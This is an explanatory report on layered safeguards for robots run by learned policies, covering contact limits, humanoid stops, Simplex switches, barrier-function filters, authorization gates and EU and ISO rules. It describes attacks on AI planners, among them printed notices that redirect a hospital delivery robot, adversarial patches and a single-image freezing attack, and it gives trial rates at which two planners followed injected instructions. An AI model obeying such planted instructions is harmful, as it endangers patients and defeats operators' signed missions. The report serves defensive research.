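Suppose, as an invented example, that the limits are 100 newtons of force and 100 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. A robot with a soft pad that touches 4 square centimetres of skin may press with 100 newtons, because the force limit applies. With a metal edge that touches 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure limit allows 10 newtons. A knife has so little contact area that the pressure limit would allow hardly any useful force.

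The tool also limits how fast the robot may move. In a simple model, the person's body acts as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact. Setting the energy of motion equal to the energy in the compressed spring gives

v_max = F / √(μk)

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the robot's moving mass, m_R, with the body part's mass, m_H, as μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H). Suppose k is 25,000 N/m, the body part has a mass of 40 kg and the robot's moving parts have a mass of 10 kg. The arm may then move at up to 0.22 m/s with the soft pad, but only 0.022 m/s with the metal edge. If the robot keeps the pad and picks up a 5 kg load, the limit falls to 0.19 m/s.

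A trapped hand needs stricter limits than a hand that the impact can push away, because the pressure lasts longer and the person can't escape. An arm that is acceptable in open space may therefore be dangerous beside a wall.

All these values depend on the tool and load settings that someone enters in the safety controller. ISO 10218-1 includes requirements for setting the position of the tool and the mass of the load. Many arms estimate contact force by subtracting the force calculated for their own movement from the force the motors are producing. The calculation uses the load setting, so a wrong setting makes the estimate wrong. A learned policy that could change the setting whenever it picked something up would control part of the safety function.

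ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because companies can validate only a whole application as collaborative. A factory can assess an arm that always moves the same rounded plastic part, but a robot run by a VLA that picks up whatever the instruction names does not have one fixed application. Designers can restrict the robot to approved tools that identify themselves to the safety controller through a separate connection. They can also set the limits for the most dangerous object within reach, though this may make the robot too slow to be useful.

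### When cutting the power causes a fall

A two-legged robot collapses without power, while a wheeled base with its brakes on can stay where it is for days. ISO describes robots like the two-legged one as having *actively controlled stability*, meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

A fall can be more dangerous than the movement that led to the stop. When a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall tips over from upright, gravity supplies all of the energy, and its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. That figure is only a guide because a real robot bends as it falls, but it is seven times the hospital robot's speed limit. A robot that tall could also reach a person 1.7 metres away as it fell, whereas the separation formula for the wheeled robot gave 1.09 metres.

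Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of its humanoid robot, Digit, as it moved from the laboratory to warehouses. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this introduced a new risk, because Digit fell when communication between the two failed.

Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep power until Digit can stop without falling over. The robot also makes a controlled stop when it loses communication. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers.

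The category 1 stop solves one problem but weakens the separation between safety and control. On the hospital robot, springs close the brakes whatever the software does. A humanoid has to keep its balance for another second or two, so its balance software becomes part of the stop. If that software has crashed or an intruder has altered it, the safety controller can only leave the motors on or let the robot fall. In Figure's humanoid, a neural network handles balance, so a controlled stop would presumably depend on a learned component.

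Designers can make safety less dependent on the learned policy that keeps a robot balanced. A small backup controller with its own balance sensors and no connection to the main network could lower the robot into a crouch. A wide wheeled base removes the need for active balancing. A barrier protects people whatever caused the fall, provided it stands beyond the robot's reach.

ISO 25785-1, the standard that will cover legged and other self-balancing industrial robots, is unfinished. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year development timeline starting in July 2025, which points to mid-2028. ISO lists the text as a committee draft under consultation. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) described a review of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and legged mobile robots and reported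 that none had appeared in final form when the review was written.

Even when finished, the standard would not cover robots used in homes, medicine or other non-industrial settings, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. A separate second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots that the standard does cover.

Some manufacturers are trying to replace physical barriers with detection. Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 and designed it to work near people without walls around it. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect people, stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision, and signals with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that the robot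 can move out of the way, and that its response depends on the kind of human presence it detects.

Sitting gives the robot a stable position before the power goes off, but it takes time. If Digit needed two seconds to sit, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.36 metres while the robot reacted and sat down. With the hospital robot's other values, the required distance would be 3.81 metres. The sensors would have to detect people at that range, around corners if possible, and the robot would sit down often in a busy aisle.

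The new design also uses a learned model, a person detector, in the safety function. The detector is much narrower than a VLA, and it can't be jailbroken because it doesn't take spoken instructions. But it can miss someone in an unusual posture, and an attacker might design a pattern that hides a person from it. Agility Robotics says developers need to measure how often such models fail, detect failures as they happen and keep checking performance after deployment. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on using AI in safety functions.

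Robots have not yet operated long enough to show that a person detector meets level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots had operated for a total of more than 65,000 hours when the company unveiled Digit 5. If a person detector had worked for all of those hours without a dangerous failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about one in 22,000 hours. To meet level d, Agility would need other evidence, such as large sets of recorded scenes, or a second sensor that detects obstacles without a learned model.

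### What stops cost, and who might want them

Frequent stops give the owner a reason to switch the safeguard off, and then it protects nobody. If 150 people a day pass within 1.09 metres of the hospital robot and each stop delays it by 12 seconds, the robot loses half an hour a day. Driving at 0.5 m/s would shrink the zone to 0.69 metres, so fewer people would enter it, but every journey would take twice as long. Curtains and reflections from wet floors also trigger stops when nobody is in the way. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking to avoid such false alarms.

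A robot can avoid some full stops by slowing down while a person is still at a distance. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a scheme in which a stopped robot can continue automatically once the person has moved back beyond the required distance, so staff don't have to come and restart it. Automatic restart is safe only if the sensors cover every place where a person could still be. Otherwise, the arm might start to move while someone is kneeling undetected beside the base.

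The same features give an attacker an easy way to stop work. A visitor can leave a cardboard box in the robot's path, aim a laser at the scanner or press the emergency stop. The hospital can't put a password on that button, because anyone who sees an accident must be able to use it. If the robot stops whenever it loses its wireless link, an attacker can also jam the link. A forced stop may make a legged robot fall. Jamming could have done this to the earlier Digit if its external safety controller communicated by radio.

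Adding sensors doesn't remove the problem. With two scanners, either of which can stop the robot, an attacker can cause a stop by deceiving only one, and false alarms roughly double. If both had to detect a person before the robot stopped, false alarms would become rare, but blinding one scanner would be enough to hide a person. The first arrangement is better for preventing injury, and the hospital has to deal with the lost work in other ways. It can have a porter ready to carry urgent medicine and avoid routes where a stopped robot would block a fire exit. It can also record where each stop happens and send someone to check any place with repeated stops, since ten in one morning beside the same window might mean sunlight on the scanner or someone with a laser.

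Attacks that freeze the policy halt the work without triggering the safety controller, because a motionless arm stays within every limit on speed, force and distance. One such attack, FreezeVLA, needs only a single image, according to The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by VicOne. An ordinary timer that alerts the pharmacy when a delivery is ten minutes late would detect the stoppage.

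## What can fixed software checks between the policy and the motors add?

A timer that flags late deliveries is a fixed check because it applies a rule an engineer wrote in advance, the same way every time. Other fixed checks can sit between the policy and the motors. A *run-time filter* checks or corrects each action before it reaches the motors. An *authorization gate* checks that an action belongs to the task an authenticated operator approved. Such software can use information that a safety controller does not receive, such as the position of a cup or the destination of a package. But it usually lacks the certification that a protective stop has, and it can make mistakes when its information is wrong.

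### A trusted controller in reserve

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, a way to use a controller that nobody can verify. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, it combines the safety of one controller with the features of another. On a robot, the learned policy would be the capable but untrusted controller. The backup would be a much simpler controller that engineers can check in full, and a switch would select which of the two drives the motors at each step.

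Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that is simple enough. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does.

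A robot's command is hard to check because often nobody can say which command would have been correct. Sha's switch instead checks whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command, which is easier. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one such rule, in which the switch predicts what would happen if the untrusted controller ran for one more interval and the trusted one took over from then on.

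Suppose the hospital robot drives towards a staircase at its speed limit of 1.0 m/s. The switch checks the robot's position every 0.05 seconds, and the trusted controller can stop the robot within 0.15 metres. When the robot is 0.22 metres from the top step, one more interval would bring it to 0.17 metres, which is enough room to brake, so the policy stays in control. At 0.17 metres, another interval would leave only 0.12 metres, too little to stop in, so the switch hands control to the trusted controller at once and the robot stops 2 centimetres from the edge. A real design would add an allowance for measurement errors and wet floors.

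The trusted controller can do more than brake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over and performs a predefined roll and pull to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The 777 should fly only in conditions that the backup could also handle. A backup controller that makes a humanoid crouch would also fit this design, provided it took over while the robot was still balanced enough to crouch.

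Engineers have since applied the design to learned controllers, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) does in two case studies. The design appeals to them because they need to verify only the switch and the trusted controller. Some specialists see this as a way to certify systems that contain a controller too complex for current certification standards.

Sha lists three conditions: the untrusted software cannot corrupt the switch or the trusted controller, the trusted controller runs on time, and it keeps working through every fault the design allows for. An ordinary operating system can break all three, since a crash that stops the switch also ends the protection. Sha and his colleagues therefore worked on putting the trusted part in a separate configurable chip.

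These conditions are harder to meet under attack. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted Simplex to resist intruders after Stuxnet had shown that malware could reach physical plants. Anyone who took over the hospital robot's main computer would also control a switch that ran on it.

### Correcting a command near a wall

Simplex replaces the policy's command completely. A run-time filter can instead change the command just enough to make it acceptable. Many filters do this with a *control barrier function*, a formula h(x) that is positive or zero when the robot's state x is safe and negative when it is not. The *safe set* contains all the safe states:

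C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

Suppose the hospital robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. If x is its distance from the wall in metres, then h(x) = x − 0.5. Every command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The inequality lets the robot approach the wall, but more and more slowly. According to *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), earlier versions required that h never decrease, which is too strict inside the safe set. Under that rule, a robot ten metres from the wall could not move one step closer.

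If the robot approaches the wall at speed u, its distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −u. The inequality then becomes

u ≤ α(x − 0.5)

With α set to 2 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from the wall | Highest permitted speed towards it |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.4 m | The robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or more |

Now suppose the robot is 0.9 metres away and the policy commands 1.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's, which means minimizing

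(u − 1.0)² + (w − 0.3)², subject to u ≤ 0.8

where w is the speed along the wall. The answer is u = 0.8 and w = 0.3. The robot approaches a little more slowly and continues along the wall as before. If the policy had commanded 0.6 m/s towards the wall, the filter would have changed nothing.

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the condition for a general robot whose state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u:

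∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here f is the movement that would happen without a command, B is the effect of the command, and ∇h is the rate at which h changes with each part of the state. The main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is that, under some technical conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies such an inequality never leaves that set. The theorem holds for any policy, including a hijacked one.

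The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. For a heavy robot, the engineer would also subtract the braking distance, for example with h = x − 0.5 − v²/(2b), where v is the speed towards the wall and b is the braking deceleration. The filter also needs an accurate distance to the wall. If the robot is 0.7 metres away but its sensors report 0.9, the filter allows 0.8 m/s, twice the correct limit, and its calculation shows no violation.

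### A filter for vision-language-action models

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a control barrier function to a VLA without retraining it. Unlike the filter in the wall example, their system, AEGIS, has to deal with objects that the robot should pick up but that its gripper could also hit. If it treated every object as an obstacle, the robot could never touch anything.

AEGIS therefore gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which identifies the single most critical obstacle, such as a red milk carton. A learned detector finds the carton in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that region into a 3D point cloud. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The barrier function h is a distance between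 the two ellipsoids, and the filter changes the VLA's command only when the command would violate the inequality. This last calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle.

For their tests, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from the LIBERO simulator. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it directly in the arm's path. The robot attempted each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. The VLA was π0.5, a successor to π0. A collision did not end an attempt, so the robot could hit something and still complete the task.

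| Group of tasks | Collision-free, VLA alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task completed, VLA alone | Task completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot both safer and more successful on average, probably because an obstacle the robot knocks over may hide or block the object it needs. When the researchers let the gripper move but not rotate, the share of runs without collisions rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task completion rose from 50.9% to 68.1%.

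However, AEGIS reduced completion of the long tasks with full movement. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA may behave erratically. A filter can thus prevent a collision but put the policy in a situation it handles badly. With rotation switched off, AEGIS increased completion of the long tasks.

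### Where the guarantee ends

The robot still collided in 31.1% of attempts with AEGIS, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle, measured it accurately and enclosed it completely. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes identified the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or the software discarded too many points and modeled the obstacle as too small. The filter also guarded only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit things.

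Results also vary widely around the average. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight versions of the Object tasks. AEGIS avoided every collision in two versions but was collision-free in only 32% of attempts at another. The paper's own method was collision-free in 46% to 100% of attempts, depending on the version. In four versions, it averaged more than the 300 steps allowed in the original tests, so the two methods' completion rates are not directly comparable.

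None of these tests included an attacker. AEGIS's vision-language model receives a camera image and the instruction, as the VLA does, so a note or patch that misleads the VLA might also make the filter guard the wrong object. The note or patch can't override the inequality itself, but enforcing the inequality does not help if h measures the distance to a harmless box while the arm swings towards a bottle of bleach.

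Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm in two tasks. The VLA alone hit the obstacles, while the VLA with the filter avoided them. The researchers present this as a demonstration and don't report success rates.

Designers could base h on distances from a certified scanner, which do not depend on recognizing objects. That would protect people and walls better, but the scanner can't distinguish the medicine box from the vase beside it. The filter relies more on learned perception as it needs more information about the scene.

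### An answer that is already out of date

Understanding a scene also takes time. Li and colleagues divide run-time defenses into two loops. The fast loop applies geometric limits to each action, while the slow loop uses language and vision-language models to judge the scene about once a second. The scene can change after the camera takes the picture, so the fast loop may use a judgment that is no longer correct.

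Suppose the hospital robot approaches something in a corridor, and a vision-language model classifies it as a box. The filter then lets the robot pass within 0.2 metres, whereas it would keep the robot 1.0 metre from a person. The model starts a new check every second and takes half a second to answer, so just before a new answer arrives, the filter is using one based on an image taken 1.5 seconds earlier. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres and could step out from behind the box.

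If the robot always assumed a person, it would wait behind the box until someone moved it. If it always trusted the latest answer, it could pass much too close to someone who had just arrived. A compromise is to widen the margin as the answer ages, for example with

m(t) = 1.0 − 0.8e^(−t/0.5)

where t is the age of the picture in seconds. The margin is 0.2 metres for a fresh picture, 0.71 metres after half a second and 0.96 metres after 1.5 seconds.

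The software has to measure the age from the moment the camera took the picture. If it started counting when the answer arrived, it would use a margin of 0.2 metres when the margin should already be 0.71. It also has to treat a missing answer as old information, not as confirmation that the corridor is clear.

With this compromise, the robot may stop for a box whenever the model is slow. It also can't protect someone who steps out immediately after a fresh picture, while the margin is still small. The certified scanner, which does not wait for a classification, has to handle fast movements. The slower model is more useful for hazards that last several seconds, such as a puddle or a patient lying on the floor.

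Kim and colleagues recommend a similar division of work. They say the check on physical actions should become more cautious, for instance by slowing the robot, while a large model is still judging a plan.

### Safe, but not what the nurse ordered

All these filters would let a robot deliver medicine to the wrong place if it drove there safely. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, call an attack that achieves this *safety-compliant mission hijacking*. In their example, an operator tells a hospital robot to take a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination, and the filters allow the new route because it is free of collisions.

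AuthGuard-R prevents this by fixing the task before the robot sets off. Software turns the operator's request into a structured *mission*, which lists the robot, the areas it may enter, the permitted actions, the package, limits such as speed, and an expiry time. A language model may help fill in these fields, but the operator has to confirm them. The operator's digital signature then protects the whole list, so the planner can't alter it unnoticed. Each mission also carries a one-time number, so an attacker can't reuse an earlier one.

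Every piece of information that reaches the planner gets a *provenance label* that identifies its source: the operator, a supervisor, trusted sensors, the camera, audio, retrieved documents, the robot's memory or the model itself. The label determines what the information may change, though it does not show whether the information is true. For example, a trusted sensor may update the robot's position. The planner may use text from the camera to learn that a door is closed, but that text can never replace the destination.

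Another program converts each action the planner proposes into a fixed format with fields for the object, destination, tool and so on. If a required field is missing or ambiguous, the program rejects the action or asks for clarification and does not guess. Two gates then check the action independently:

Execute(a) = G_A(a) ∧ G_S(a)

G_A is the authorization gate, G_S is the safety gate and ∧ means "and". The robot acts only when both accept.

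| Proposed action | Safety gate | Authorization gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Station 101 along a clear corridor | Accepts | Accepts | The robot drives |
| Drive to Station 101 with a person in the way | Rejects | Accepts | The robot waits |
| Drive to Station 103 because of the notice | Accepts | Rejects | The robot stops or asks the operator |

If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination. The delivery takes longer, but someone with the authority to change the destination makes the decision.

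AuthGuard-R uses this signature to compare the content of a command with the task, which the tags on network commands do not do. AuthGuard-R also differs from RoboGuard, whose general rules apply to every task. No general rule forbids Station 103, and tomorrow's delivery may go there.

Some actions need more than one approval. Driving through a public corridor might need only an operator's signature, while entering a restricted area would also need a supervisor's. The planner can't avoid these approvals by describing the action differently, because the fixed format determines the action's risk level.

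### What the 240 trials tested

Chepuri and Srivastava tried to make two planners depart from signed missions. They used six kinds of attack, including changing the destination, swapping the object, entering a forbidden area and exceeding a numerical limit. They used fixed wordings in half the trials, while in the other half a second copy of the planner's model rewrote the attack after each response.

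| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the attack | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The Haiku planner departed from the mission in 19% of its trials and the Qwen planner in 72%. Haiku's failures were concentrated, since it swapped the object in 17 of 20 trials but never entered a forbidden area. The gate's results did not vary with the planner, because it compares fields regardless of how persuasive the attack was.

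In a separate test, the researchers wrote 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorized. A safety gate alone accepted all 11. With both gates, the system rejected all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions. The researchers chose the 11 to satisfy the safety rules, so the test shows that a safety gate can accept unauthorized actions, but not how often this happens.

The 109 rejections show that the program applied its rule correctly in these cases, but not that a robot with AuthGuard-R would resist every hijacking. Both planners were small models, and no robot moved, even in simulation. The test software attached the provenance labels itself, but a working robot would have to keep camera text separate from operator instructions as both passed through several programs. The test included seven legitimate actions, too few to show how often the gate would block ordinary work.

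In one early failure, the signed mission omitted the condition that the robot could return to its base only when its battery was low. When an attack made the planner send the robot back, the gate accepted the action because the mission as written allowed it. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. Similarly, if a nurse confirms room 14 instead of room 12, the gate will enforce the wrong room.

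The gate also depends on accurate information about what the robot is doing. If the robot's map places it at Station 101 when it is at Station 103, the gate may approve the handover at the wrong station. If a VLA carries out the step "pick up package 1", the gate can authorize the step but can't check the movements, so a barcode scan would have to confirm that the arm picked up the right package.

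Rejecting an action leaves the delivery unfinished, so someone who only wants to delay it can keep putting up notices. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, relieving a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe place. They also warn that the robot must not run the planner's raw commands if the gate crashes.

A planner that resists attacks through notices is still useful. When Haiku ignored an attack, the robot could have continued to the right station, whereas it would have had to stop, plan again or ask for help when the gate rejected an action.

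### Should the safeguards be separate modules?

Kim and colleagues argue for combining checks like these as *modular guardrails*, separate safeguards that inspect everything on its way to the motors and that the policy cannot bypass. A *decision gate* rejects unsuitable plans, and an *action gate* corrects or blocks unsafe movements. Engineers can test, replace or update one safeguard without retraining the policy.

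They argue this partly because training and physical filters each leave a gap, as when a robot hands someone a knife. They add that a model that judges plans may be too slow to prevent a collision, and that the guardrails must be independent of the policy, ideally trained on different data.

Separate modules can still work against each other if they aren't coordinated. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper. In a coordinated design, the decision gate would let the robot continue as long as the action gate could keep the pan 1.0 metre from the child, instead of the 0.3 metres used for an ordinary obstacle. The robot would slow down and put the pan on a surface farther away.

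This is a position paper, and the hot pan is a thought experiment. The paper makes a good case that each existing method leaves a gap, but it does not prove that modular guardrails are *necessary*, as its title claims. A better-trained policy or some other design might close enough of the gaps for a particular job. Advocates of building safety into the model can also point out that nobody can write rules for every situation in a home, and that a trained model can at least generalize to new ones.

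Kim and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they consider it infeasible to specify every task and hazard in an open-ended setting. A medicine delivery fits easily into a signed mission because it has one package, one destination and a deadline. "Clean up the living room" is harder to specify, because listing every object the robot may move would take longer than tidying the room. A broad mission, such as permission to move anything off the floor and throw away rubbish, would leave the robot to decide whether a child's drawing is rubbish. If a note on the table described the drawing as rubbish, the authorization gate would have no signed field that contradicted the note.

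The owner could still set some fixed limits, such as requiring the robot to stay in the living room, leave the stove alone and ask before throwing anything away. These rules are short enough to write and check, though a robot that asks about every piece of paper would soon annoy its owner. For the remaining decisions, Kim and colleagues propose that a language model judge the plan and that the robot ask the user when uncertainty is high. They acknowledge that such a judge may share training data, and therefore errors, with the policy it checks.

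## What do standards and laws require of these layers?

A manufacturer can leave out most of the safeguards described so far unless a rule requires them. Laws bind whoever sells the robot, while standards are voluntary, although a customer can demand them in a contract. If a manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Union has officially linked to a law, EU authorities presume that its product meets the parts of that law the standard covers. The laws discussed here are European, and the main one for robots applies from 20 January 2027.

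### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has two parts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is for manufacturers and treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because a bare arm has no task yet. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for the companies that turn the arm into a working installation, and covers the work from integration to decommissioning. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

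Both parts gained cybersecurity requirements in 2025. Part 1 has one cybersecurity clause on the robot's design and another on its instruction handbook, and ISO limits both to cybersecurity that affects the robot's safety. The standard would therefore cover a stolen login used to raise the arm's speed limit, but not stolen camera recordings. Part 1 has no separate clause on machine learning, so a learned person detector would presumably have to be as reliable as a laser scanner doing the same job.

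Besides healthcare robots such as the hospital robot, ISO excludes military, law-enforcement and consumer robots from Part 1.

The United States adopts ISO 10218 as ANSI R15.06, and Canada adopts it as CSA Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that new versions of both were in progress and expected in 2025.

### Attacks on the safety controller

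IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), usually called IEC TS 63074, applies the industrial security standard IEC 62443 to the controls that keep a machine safe. It deals with attacks that could stop a safety controller from working properly, including those that reach it through other parts of the machine. Its countermeasures cover remote access, wireless links, portable devices and network layout. It would apply to the default password on MiR's safety controller.

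IEC TS 63074 does not cover deliberate changes to wiring, physical bypasses, or attacks that do not affect safety. IEC refers readers to IEC 62443 for the last of these. If a printed note makes the hospital robot's policy choose the wrong ward while the safety controller works normally, the specification does not apply. It would apply if a hijacked policy could change the safety controller's limits.

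### When a safety function uses AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, does not rule out a learned component in a safety function. It covers three cases: AI that performs a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A learned person detector that triggers a stop is an example of the first case, and a laser scanner that stops a robot run by a VLA is an example of the second.

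In the first case, it is difficult to show that the component is reliable enough. ISO/IEC considers it possible to show that a model meets safety requirements when engineers understand scientifically how its inputs relate to its outputs. Often they lack that understanding, and then they have no complete specification to test against. The architectural measures include switching away from the AI when it behaves abnormally, as in the Simplex architecture, and supervising it with fixed constraints.

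Feng and colleagues credit TR 5469 with formalizing the convergence of safety and security. That seems generous, because the report's section on malicious inputs is only about one page long, and technical reports describe methods but don't impose requirements.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The German standards body DIN lists the same three cases for Part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. According to BSI, the British standards body, the new text includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

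### A binding law for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies to manufacturers that sell machines in the EU under their own name or build them for their own use, and to importers and distributors. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale. The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, and many household appliances.

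Unlike ISO 10218, it has no general exclusion for healthcare or public places, so it should cover the hospital robot. Several of its requirements would have addressed failures described in earlier sections:

| Requirement | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard | The Vision 60's external ports opened its internal network |
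| Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against corruption | Default credentials let an attacker disable safety features on MiR's robots |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | Staff at the Saudi plant did not know that intruders had changed the safety controller |
| Protective devices must not be easy to bypass | Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking |
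| Losing a wireless connection must not create a hazard | An early Digit fell when it lost contact with its safety controller |

The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a learned policy could not adjust the safety controller's load setting if a wrong value could injure someone.

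A hospital may later replace the robot's model. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned software change counts as a *substantial modification* if it creates or increases a risk that requires new guards or protective devices, or better stability. A new policy that makes the arm swing more widely could meet this definition, but one that only improves the robot's choice of route probably would not.

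### Outside assessment of learned safety components

The Regulation allows a learned component to perform a safety function. It requires an independent assessment before sale for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for similar systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessors examine only that system, not the whole machine.

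The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning after sale, but it may not cover one whose weights the manufacturer freezes after training. The frozen detector would need outside assessment under this rule if the term covers any system whose behaviour came from machine learning, but not if it covers only systems that are still evolving. The broader reading would protect people better, because freezing the weights does not remove a detector's errors.

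The wording also matters for humanoids, because a neural network that a robot needs to keep its balance while it stops arguably performs part of the safety function. A VLA that only moves an arm, with a conventional safety controller beside it, performs no part of that function. The robot's manufacturer could therefore have the learned person detector assessed without ever submitting the much larger model that chooses the robot's actions.

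In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the rules on protection against corruption and on logging safety software until 11 December 2027, because the matching standards would not appear until late 2026. IBF Solutions also reported a delay to one of these standards, prEN 50742, which covers protection against corruption. Some associations also wanted to postpone the outside assessment of AI until at least 24 months after official guidance on it. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, opposed both postponements.

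The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but kept the January 2027 date. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendments, which concern Articles 8, 20 and 47. Postponing the date would have allowed almost eleven more months of sales without these protections. The complaint about late standards is still reasonable, since manufacturers have little time to redesign a robot after a standard appears.

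### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July amendments are part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. Before the Omnibus, a robot containing high-risk AI would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full high-risk requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery to another list in the AI Act, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to machines directly. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

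The requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add rules reflecting the AI Act's provisions on risk management, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and incident reporting. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply to robots without them for about 18 months from January 2027. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

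Whether these additions will apply to a VLA is uncertain. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law also requires an outside assessment of the machine. Under the Omnibus, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it is used solely for automation or convenience and has no bearing on safety. A VLA that can swing a metal arm seems to be a safety component. Its manufacturer could argue that it isn't, because the safety controller prevents injury whatever the VLA does. Even if that argument failed, the machine might not need an outside assessment, in which case the VLA would not be high-risk.

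The learned policy of a robot with a strong, separate safety controller may therefore get the least scrutiny. That makes sense for injuries caused by speed or force, but not for errors such as delivering antibiotics to the wrong room.

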